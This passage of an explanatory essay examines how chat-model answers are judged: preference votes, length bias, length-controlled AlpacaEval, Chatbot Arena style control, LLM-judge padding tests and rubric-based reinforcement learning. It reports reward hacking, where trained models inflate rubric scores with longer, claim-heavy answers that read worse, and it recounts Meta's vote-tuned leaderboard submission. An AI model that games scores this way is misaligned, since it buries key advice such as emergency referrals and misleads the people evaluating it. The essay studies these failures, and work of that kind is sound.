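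Another result from Steyvers and colleagues supports this. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and it matched the model's 82% of the time. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions, so trusting the model more would have raised their scores slightly.

When the team selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal certainty, readers became better at recognising which answers were likely to be wrong. But their own answers didn't become more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one. So an explanation can help readers judge whether an answer is reliable without helping them reach the right one, at least when they have no other source to consult.

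### Can an explanation be long enough to expose its own mistake?

The tenant in the invented example could catch the mistake by reading the clause. In other cases, a reader needs the answer's explanation to catch a mistake. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested this possibility with 24 professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and consulting. Each judged 15 answers to critical-thinking questions, with explanations of 42 to 150 words written by GPT-5. In seven of the answers, the team had changed the final conclusion but not the reasoning, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch.

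The team sorted the explanations into three groups by length. Using a statistical model, it estimated that people recognised wrong answers 25% of the time with short explanations, 54% with medium ones and 31% with long ones. They accepted right answers 72%, 81% and 80% of the time, respectively. Medium explanations did best on both measures, which fits the idea that readers need some reasoning to check but lose track of a longer argument.

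The evidence for that curve is weak. The 95% intervals for wrong answers overlap, running from 13% to 42%, from 36% to 71% and from 17% to 49%. Each question had only one explanation, and the seven wrong ones were split among three length groups, an average of just over two per group. One unusually easy question among the medium-length explanations could produce much of the peak. The longest explanation was 150 words, which is short for a current chat answer, as are the long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

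### A model tuned to win votes

Meta's release of the open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 tested what happens when a developer aims for votes on a public leaderboard. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, credited "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on LMArena, formerly known as Chatbot Arena. That score put it in second place, but the version people could download was a different one.

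According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version of Llama 4 wrote longer and more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It fell to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. By April 12 that version ranked 32nd, though The Decoder notes that neighbouring models often had very similar scores.

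LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to optimise for human preference. Willison also quotes LMArena's promise to change the leaderboard's rules so the confusion wouldn't recur. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that the model was a chat-optimised variant, one of many it experiments with. The article adds that the leaderboard's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed reports of uneven quality to services that were still setting the models up.

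In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

Everyone involved therefore accepted that Meta had submitted a model other than the one it released. That makes the ranking misleading about the released model but doesn't show that the experimental model's answers were bad. LMArena complained about disclosure, not about long answers or emoticons. The votes for the experimental version were genuine, so it was better by the standard of the quick vote.

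The episode didn't produce the evidence needed to apply the other two standards. Votes from a side-by-side comparison can't show whether the longer answers contained more mistakes or whether people would still have liked the style after a month of daily use. Critics widely dismissed Llama 4 as a dud (Fortune, 2026), but they were judging the released models. The released version's 32nd place also doesn't settle how capable it was. It ranked 15th of the 101 models that Epoch AI tracked at the time, according to Epoch's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines results from tests with set answers.

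The leaderboard also allowed developers to test models before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) attributes more than a dozen private variants on the site to Meta. If a developer submits many variants and publishes the score of the one with the most votes, it is doing best-of-n selection with the public as the reward model. Some of the winner's lead will then come from luck and some from whatever voters reward in a quick comparison.

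### What people do with the answer

Evidence on outcomes is scarce compared with the number of preference votes, and several recent experiments are relevant but don't show whether longer answers help users. The closest on reading time is *Is That Clear?* (2026), in which people who first answered clarifying questions spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing the model's response, compared with 80.7 seconds for people who had not. They also took about a quarter less time on the evaluation that followed. But the experiment varied the clarifying questions, not the length of the answer, and the 26-second reduction doesn't count the time spent on those questions.

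A shorter reading time is also hard to interpret, because the reader may have found what they needed sooner or may have trusted the response and stopped checking. In this experiment, people spent about as long reviewing responses that broke one of the user's constraints as responses that met them all, so review time alone gave no sign that they had noticed the errors.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) compared three chat models whose first replies had median lengths of 87 words for Gemini, 151 for ChatGPT and 191 for Claude. The number of words people received didn't predict the shift in how they prioritized different values after the conversation. This result is a reason not to assume that more text always has more influence, but the experiment could have missed an effect about three times as large as the one it estimated. The models also differed in much besides length.

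Ratings of usefulness cannot replace outcomes, because they depend on more than the text. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that the delay before a response changed how useful people rated it.

People probably rely on votes largely because a vote takes a minute and doesn't require an answer key. Measuring whether answers lead to correct decisions takes more work. Suppose short answers lead to a correct decision 80% of the time and long ones 75% of the time. If each person makes one decision, an experiment needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each person has to act on the answer, and someone has to establish what the correct decision was.

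### The case for respecting the vote

One objection to replacing votes with expert verdicts or measured outcomes is that it is paternalistic to give people shorter answers for their own good when they choose longer ones. Someone who enjoys a chatty reply with emoticons isn't making a mistake. Many conversations also have no outcome to measure, because the person is curious or wants to think aloud. Judging these conversations by time taken or tasks finished would impose a purpose the users never had.

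Considered judgments aren't reliable enough to take precedence automatically, either. The programming evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment spent over nine minutes on each of the trained model's programs and still misjudged 45.7% of them. In GDPval, other experts often preferred work that the first expert had rejected. People who thought they knew better than GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 were usually mistaken. Judging answers by their outcomes is also unreliable, since a sound recommendation can end badly through luck, and a measure such as time saved would favour answers so discouraging that people give up early.

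These are good reasons to take votes seriously, but a vote shows what someone wants only to the extent that they understand what they are voting for. The tenant who chose the longer answer wanted to know the notice period, and did not know that the answer contained an error that would mean paying an extra month's rent. Correcting that vote overrides a false belief. Penalising emoticons is different because it would override the voter's taste. A developer can distinguish such cases by pointing out the error to the voter and asking again. If the preference doesn't change, the developer has no obvious ground for overruling it.

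This test is harder to apply when the extra text is true and relevant, because there is no error to point out. The natural substitute is to ask people, after they have acted on an answer, which one they would rather have had. Users still judge for themselves, but their judgment better reflects the outcome. The tenant who missed the deadline, for example, would now prefer the answer that gave it in the second sentence.

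A delayed verdict has weaknesses too. People may forget the details, blame the answer for bad luck or justify the time they spent reading. Training on such verdicts also rewards the model for influencing them, and Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has already created incentives to mislead in real products. Verdicts also reflect only what users find out. A tenant who waits an extra month because of an overcautious answer, and never learns that they could have left sooner, will still recommend the answer.

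## Whether comparing answers at equal length removes a bias or removes quality

Asking people again after they have acted on an answer is slow and expensive, so evaluators usually keep the quick votes and try to correct them. The most common correction is length control, which estimates which model would have won if both answers had been equally long. If a model wins 65% of ordinary comparisons but only 50% at equal length, its whole lead seems to come from length. The correction removes a bias if judges reward length itself, but it removes credit for quality if they reward the useful content that makes answers longer.

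### Confounders and mediators

Larger fires bring more fire engines and do more damage, so damage rises with the number of engines even though the engines don't cause it. The size of the fire is a confounder, a common cause that makes two other things correlated. Anyone who wants to know how the engines affect damage should compare fires of the same size.

A mediator is a step on the way from a cause to its effect. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is the mediator, and comparing only patients with equal blood pressure would make the drug look useless.

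In a comparison of two chat models, the cause is which model wrote the answer, and the effect is the judge's verdict. A model determines the length of its own answers, so length can be a mediator between cause and effect. The length of an answer doesn't influence which model wrote it, so strictly speaking length can't be a confounder, although researchers often call it one.

Content can confound the relationship between length and the verdict. An answer with five relevant facts will tend to be longer than one with two, and a judge may prefer it for the extra facts. Longer answers will then win more often even if the judge pays no attention to length. An analyst who has measured length but not content can't tell whether the judge prefers the extra facts or the extra length, and adjusting for length removes both effects.

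### Human votes on summaries

Stiennon and colleagues had this problem in 2020, because their trained models wrote summaries that were both longer and more popular than the human-written ones. They fitted a logistic regression to their labellers' comparisons, using two pieces of information: where each summary came from and the ratio of the two lengths. Written out, a regression of this kind is

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \theta_i - \theta_j + \phi \log\frac{\ell_i}{\ell_j}$$

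where $\theta$ is the strength of each source, $\ell$ is the length of its summary, and $\phi$ is the weight of length. To get a length-controlled win rate, the team set the last term to zero, as if both summaries were equally long.

Controlling for length lowered the trained models' win rate against human-written summaries by about 5%, and the largest model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over a same-size model trained only to imitate human summaries. So most of the improvement was not due to length, at least in this early experiment with short summaries.

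The one-third that the regression attributed to length may include real quality, because a summary usually needs more words to cover more of a post's important information. Labellers also rated the summaries on separate scales, and the trained models improved most on coverage of that information.

The team's results on news articles show how the regression can attribute differences in content to length. Labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7. Text copied from an article's first three sentences scored 6.23 on average, while the human-written reference summaries scored 5.54. But the copied text was about 50% longer, and the regression predicted that it would score 5.68 at the references' length, which attributes four-fifths of the difference in scores to length.

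The researchers then read 143 of the judgments. In 20 cases, the labeller had rated the copied text at least 3 points higher than the reference summary. Leaving out these cases would have narrowed the gap by about 0.5 points, though removing the most lopsided results would narrow any gap. The labellers' reasons were about content. Of the 20 references, 13 omitted a key point of the article and 10 contained information that wasn't in it. A missing key point makes a summary shorter and worse, and the result appears in the regression as an effect of length.

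The link between length and rating also differed between models. In the news summaries, an additional 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher for the largest trained model and 0.38 points higher for the imitation model of the same size. Diminishing returns can't explain this, because the trained model's summaries were longer, at 175 characters against 127. If labellers just preferred longer summaries, 100 extra characters should have raised ratings by about the same amount for either model. The paper gives no margins of error for these slopes, but they suggest that the trained model's extra text was better.

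### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, the benchmark of 805 instructions, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers with a baseline model's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both sets of answers had the same length. They modelled the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

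where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability.

The first part is the difference in strength between the models. In the second, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 76% of the maximum effect, and one three standard deviations longer gets over 99%. The last part accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

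The team first estimated the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard. It then fitted the other terms for each model separately, so that adding a new model wouldn't change existing scores. Finally, it removed the length term and averaged the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions. The result still behaves like a win rate, because a model gets exactly 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%.

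To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues prompted models to be as concise as possible or to answer in as much detail as possible:

| Model | Raw win rate: concise / standard / detailed | Length-controlled: concise / standard / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (also the baseline) | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

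The team considers the smaller changes an improvement, partly because people use the leaderboard to compare models rather than prompts. If one sentence in a prompt can raise a model's score by 14 points, the raw score isn't a very good measure of the model. However, Hu and colleagues found that people also preferred GPT-4's answers when a prompt asked for detail, with a win rate of 61.6% on the same instructions. A correction that reduces such a gain to 1.6 points has probably removed some quality that people noticed. It also treats extra text as padding that any model could add on request, even though a model can add facts only if it has learned them.

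The main evidence for the length correction is that it brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which comes from human votes. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The Arena ranking that the team used was not adjusted for length, and its voters also favour longer answers. Even so, AlpacaEval's ranking agreed with it better once the effect of length was removed. The most likely explanation is that the raw AlpacaEval scores had rewarded length more than people do, perhaps because some developers had optimised for the benchmark. The models that lost the most places were open ones trained with RLHF, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were short, rose 20 places. This supports correcting AlpacaEval, but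 it doesn't show that a ranking should ignore length entirely. Removing only part of its effect might have brought the ranking even closer to the voters' preferences.

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to exploit the correction. They kept the few GPT-4 answers that did much better than the baseline's at about the same length, and cut all the others down to a few characters. The cut answers lost because they had almost no content, but the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would win far more often at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, while the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length effect lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, with almost no change for models whose answers had not been manipulated.

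Nobody is likely to submit such answers by accident, but a milder form of the same error can occur. If a model leaves out useful material on questions it knows little about, its short answers will lose because they lack content, and the length correction will partly offset those losses.

The length bands that Singhal and colleagues used and AdapAlpaca's matched references don't hold content fixed either.

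### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, added a similar correction to its ranking of models by public votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) calls this style control because it adjusts for the number of headings, lists and bold elements as well as for length in tokens. For each feature $f$, the group calculated

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

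and rescaled the results so that the features would be comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

LMSYS then added these features to the Bradley-Terry model it already used to turn votes into scores. The fit gives each language model a strength and each feature a coefficient, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. Unlike length-controlled AlpacaEval, which estimates a separate effect of length for each language model, style control uses the same coefficients for all models.

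| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival should win about 56% of the time, all else equal. The same difference in the number of lists should give a win rate of only about 51%.

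The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so when the regression omits length, the list coefficient also reflects the effect of length. The length coefficient can likewise reflect the effect of useful content that goes with length, because the regression doesn't measure how much of it each answer contains.

The adjustment changed some ranks considerably (models can share a rank):

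| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS presented these changes as an answer to users who had wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The adjusted ranking looks more plausible, since the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini no longer share sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but agreement with what users already believed is weak evidence that the method has separated style from substance. LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality in ways the regression doesn't account for. It gave the example of worked steps, which make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more likely to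 be right. The group planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length and Markdown directly.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* introduces a later version that also adjusts for emojis and for how positive or negative an answer sounds. The site, now called Arena, acknowledges that this analysis is observational too.

Visitors now seem to see the adjusted text ranking first. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, which tracks the site, labels the style-controlled table of October 28, 2026 as the default view. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site switched its ranking for search models back to the ordinary method, because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat.

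In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two more biases in one kind of comparison. One is that voters tend to favour the answer on the left. Correcting for position is much safer than correcting for length, because an answer's position doesn't affect how many facts it contains. The more closely a feature is tied to content, the harder it is to justify removing its whole effect.

### Two explanations for the same results

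More votes of the same kind wouldn't settle whether comparing answers at equal length removes a bias or removes quality. In an invented example, Model A's answers average 200 words, Model B's average 400, and B wins 65 of 100 comparisons. In another 100 comparisons, B's answers happen to be about as long as A's, and each model wins 50.

Readers may choose B's answers more often only because longer answers look more thorough, even though A's are equally informative. Or they may choose them because they include useful facts that A leaves out, in which case B loses its advantage at 200 words because it has no room for those facts. In both cases, a regression would attribute all of B's lead to length and rate the two models as equally strong.

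Evaluators can separate the two explanations by doubling the length of one of A's answers without adding facts, then asking readers to compare the longer version with the original.

| Comparison | Wins if readers like bulk | Wins if readers want the extra content |
|---|---|---|
| B against A at their usual lengths | 65 | 65 |
| B against A at equal length | 50 | 50 |
| A with padding against the original A | 65 | 50 |
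| B condensed to A's length, with every fact kept, against A | 50 | 65 |

Readers who like length itself would choose the padded answer 65 times out of 100. Readers who care only about content would choose it 50 times, or less often if they also dislike reading padding. A result in between suggests a mixture of the two. If readers choose the padded answer 58 times, padding alone produces about half of the length effect, measured in log-odds.

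The last row of the table shows that "equal length" has more than one meaning. B could shorten its answers by leaving out facts or by stating the same facts in fewer words. A regression estimates the first comparison if B's short answers usually contain fewer facts. But someone who suspects that B's answers are wordy probably wants the second.

Researchers can use the same logic when training a reward model. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) build pairs of answers with similar content but different lengths, and other pairs with similar lengths but different content.

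### Edited answers and real judges

In a 2020 experiment, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries, then checked whether other people preferred the improved versions and whether reward models scored them higher. When the improved version was longer, people preferred it 88.6% of the time and the larger reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time. When it was shorter, people preferred it 76.2% of the time, but the same model scored it higher only 66.0% of the time.

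People may have preferred the longer edits more often because those edits were better or because people also like length. But people and the reward model judged the same edits, so differences in edit quality can't explain why the reward model preferred longer edits as often as people did but preferred shorter ones 10 points less often. That gap is good evidence that the reward model had a length bias relative to people.

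*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran a padding test and a cutting test on five LLM judges between April and June 2025, so none of the judges is current. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions, averaging 64 words, then expanded them to an average of 178 words by elaborating without adding facts. The cutting test used 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words, cut at the end of a sentence to leave about 40% of the text.

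The cutting test checks whether a judge recognises a complete answer. A judge that only counted words would also pass, so the test is informative only alongside the padding test. A judge that responds to content should choose the complete answer in the cutting test and show no preference for the longer one in the padding test.

Soumik reports the padding results as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The table converts them into wins per 100, counting ties as half a win, so that they can be compared with the invented example. The judges used a brief prompt, a prompt that required step-by-step analysis, and a combined prompt that added a list of criteria and showed each pair in both orders.

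| Judge | Longer answer in padding test, brief prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Combined prompt | Complete answer in cutting test, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72 | 73 | 78 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 70 | 66 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 66 | 68 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 63 | 64 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 53 | 57 | 100 |

With the brief prompt, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro resemble the readers who like bulk, while GPT-4o and Claude resemble those who want content. All five judges usually recognised the complete answer, although Llama missed 3 of 25. Correcting every judge for length by the same amount would therefore be a mistake, because it would remove some real bias from Llama's verdicts but mostly remove quality from Claude's.

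The differences between judges are uncertain because there were only 50 pairs, which gives each win rate a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer answers, but the results for GPT-4o and Claude with the brief prompt are consistent with no preference. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is too, unless it declared many ties.

In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be expanded was also shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the longer answer in each was the one without deliberate padding. Even deliberate expansion may improve some answers. Ten of the questions are on creative writing and ten are on mathematics. A longer story may be better even if it contains no new facts, and spelling out a step in a calculation may help a reader follow it. Some of the preference for longer answers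 may therefore be due to their quality.

The differences in results between prompts also make it hard to treat every preference for the longer version as an error. On a separate set of 400 comparisons with human votes, the combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0% and Llama's from 65.0% to 69.5%. With this prompt, all three judges also chose the longer answer more often in the padding test. The people may have liked longer answers too, or careful analysis may have made the judges notice something useful in the elaboration. GPT-4o's preference for length rose even more, but its agreement with people hardly changed.

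These tests also don't show how Chatbot Arena's voters would respond to padding, and a correction that suits an LLM judge may not suit them. The example of Llama and Claude suggests even two scorers of the same kind can need different corrections. Correcting the Arena ranking with any confidence would require showing its voters both padded and original answers.

### What an adjusted score can show

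An adjusted score is most informative when a lead survives the adjustment. If B still beat A 60 times out of 100 at equal length, a preference for longer answers would be unlikely to explain B's whole advantage. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues' model was still preferred to human-written summaries 65% of the time after adjusting for length. Such evidence still depends on the regression having the right form and on the labellers having good judgment, because a length correction doesn't account for false claims or flattery that add no length.

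When a model's lead disappears after adjusting for length, the votes give no evidence that it improved in anything other than length and whatever comes with it. This can be enough to reject a claim that the model reasons better or follows instructions more closely. But the adjusted score can't show whether the model learned to pad its answers or to include more useful content, so it doesn't justify calling the longer answers reward hacking.

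The raw and adjusted scores together can sometimes give a range for how often an answer would win on content alone. In the invented example, B's content alone would win between 50 and 65 comparisons, provided that judges don't dislike extra words for their own sake and that B's longer answers contain at least as much of value as its shorter ones. The first condition fails if a judge dislikes padding. Suppose padding an answer to twice its length would lower its wins from 50 to 44, about what Claude Sonnet 4's result would suggest. B would then have won its 65 comparisons despite its length, and its content alone would win about 70.

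A single length adjustment can also hide opposite effects. Suppose doubling an answer's length raises its win rate to 65% on questions that need detail and lowers it to 35% on questions that need a short reply. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the estimated length effect is zero and the score doesn't change, even though length affected every question. Style control in Chatbot Arena has this weakness because it uses one length coefficient for all prompts in a ranking. Length-controlled AlpacaEval gives each model its own coefficient, but uses the same one for a request for a detailed guide and a request for a single date.

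## Whether extra content that looks relevant helps

Extra sentences that are on topic and often true are harder to judge than padding, and adjusting for length can't show whether they help. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. Advice on fluids, light clothing and how to take a temperature is relevant, but the parent mainly needs to know whether to see a doctor tonight. The extra advice may be useful if the parent still finds that answer, but it does harm if it hides the answer or if some of it is wrong.

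Some of the best evidence on extra content that looks relevant comes from experiments that train models with rubrics. A rubric scores separate items, so researchers can see which additions raise the total score.

### Adding up a checklist

A rubric for training lists what an answer to a particular prompt should contain or avoid, and gives each criterion a weight. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define the basic reward as a weighted sum of these verdicts, though some methods combine them differently. Dividing by the total of the positive weights gives

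$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Faults can have negative weights, and a total below zero counts as zero.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a rubric for answering a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what the cause could be. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points. Repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident earns 8, and mentioning whiplash or a strained neck earns 7. An answer with only these two remarks would therefore outscore one that only lists the warning signs. The criteria on recognising an emergency are worth 59 points in total, so an answer that failed all of them could still score 75%.

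When a score is the sum of separate criteria, meeting a criterion adds the same amount whatever else the answer contains. If a model can learn to mention whiplash more easily than to recognise an emergency, training will probably improve the first more. The extra sentences will be true and relevant, but the answer may still lack the most important advice.

### What rubrics ask for

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions with rubrics from the public collection RubricHub. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in some runs, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B did so in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the same answers.

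GPT-4o-mini often gave credit for content that only looked relevant. By the end of the medical run, the whole panel rejected 65% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met, up from 39% early in training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the errors across all runs, the judge accepted an answer that met only one part of a multi-part requirement. In about a fifth, it accepted text that was on the right topic but lacked the specific claim the criterion asked for.

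Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found that training against such a judge for too long can lower the scores a different judge gives. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to a separate set of difficult health questions. Claude's scores peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and averaged 28.2% late in training, while GPT-4o-mini's scores for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step raised Claude's late average to 30.1%, perhaps because no single shortcut then earned points every time.

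A more accurate judge reduces these errors, but the rubric can still omit something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model that GPT-OSS-120B had judged, using 500 prompts. When the panel models had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what they thought had changed:

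| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had grown from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight was on criteria that reward including something and only 8.6% on criteria against faults. (A language model sorted the criteria, and the rest fitted neither group.)

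| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met by original model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Good style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All that reward inclusion** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
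| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Nothing the rubric rules out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All against faults** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Scores for disclaimers improved most, as expected if training favours whatever is easy to add. But disclaimers count for little in the total score, so they produced only about a fifth of its rise. Nearly half came from specific statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. Much of the added content therefore looks like real information, which makes it harder to explain why the judges without a rubric liked the answers less.

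### More claims and more errors

The instructions for those judges explain part of this. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. On the scale for factual correctness, an answer with one or two minor errors got a 5, and an answer with three or four errors got a 3. An answer with twice as many claims and the same proportion of errors can therefore get a lower rating.

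When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The trained model may have written many more sentences that were, on average, about as reliable as before.

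If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 30 claims has a 79% chance. The higher risk matters a lot to someone who will act on everything in the answer, but less to someone who needs only the main recommendation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar effect in a much more capable model. In conversations where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. But its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

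The risk of error also changes which facts are worth including. Let $q$ be the chance that a fact is right, $b$ its value if it is right, $h$ the harm it does if it is wrong, and $e$ the effort of reading it. The fact is worth adding if

$$qb > (1-q)h + e$$

In the five-fact example, a patient reader spends 0.4 units of effort on each fact. If each fact has a 5% chance of being wrong, the first fact, worth 8 units, should be included unless an error would do more than 144 units of harm. The fifth, worth 0.5, should be included only if an error would do less than 1.5. So a fact that adds little has to be much safer than one that adds a lot, even when the reader hardly minds the length.

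The disagreement was much smaller on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On those prompts, the same trained model's average overall rating without a rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Where both sets of judges had a clear preference, the judges without a rubric chose the original model's answer 57% of the time. The prompts are a more likely explanation for the smaller disagreement than the rubrics, since answers to them grew by a factor of 1.7 during training instead of 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues link the result to HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, but the model never trained on those rubrics and the judges without a rubric never saw them. All of these results come from one training run in each set-up.

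### Higher coverage, lower appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses HealthBench to measure coverage and appropriateness separately. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble those in a training rubric. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training used RubricHub's medical rubrics and neither set of HealthBench criteria.

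When the team trained Qwen3-4B on the usual weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. In three repeated runs on a sample of 300 prompts, about 60% of the fall in appropriateness happened in the first 50 of 300 training steps.

In one HealthBench conversation, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and, according to the judge, met neither of the two physician criteria for this case. Under the first, the reply must include a suitably urgent recommendation to seek care, without so much text that it could distract the parent. Under the second, the model must either find out what it needs to determine whether this is an emergency or give advice for each likely situation. In another example, the reply first tells the user to call 911 after 2,165 characters,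 which would take about a minute and a half to read.

The criterion on urgent care partly penalizes length itself, so longer answers were bound to cause some of the fall in appropriateness. Physicians wrote the criterion because they expect a parent to miss advice that is hard to find, so this penalty isn't a flaw in the measure.

An answer can include more of what a rubric asks for and still give the main advice clearly. The team also fine-tuned the same model on example answers that RubricHub had released, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about as high as under the best of the rubric rewards. The example answers may have come from a better model than Qwen3-4B, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

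### Why shortening the answers barely helped

If length alone had caused the damage, shortening the answers should have repaired much of it. The team halved the maximum response length in training and also tried several changes to the reward. The table shows averages over three runs of each version.

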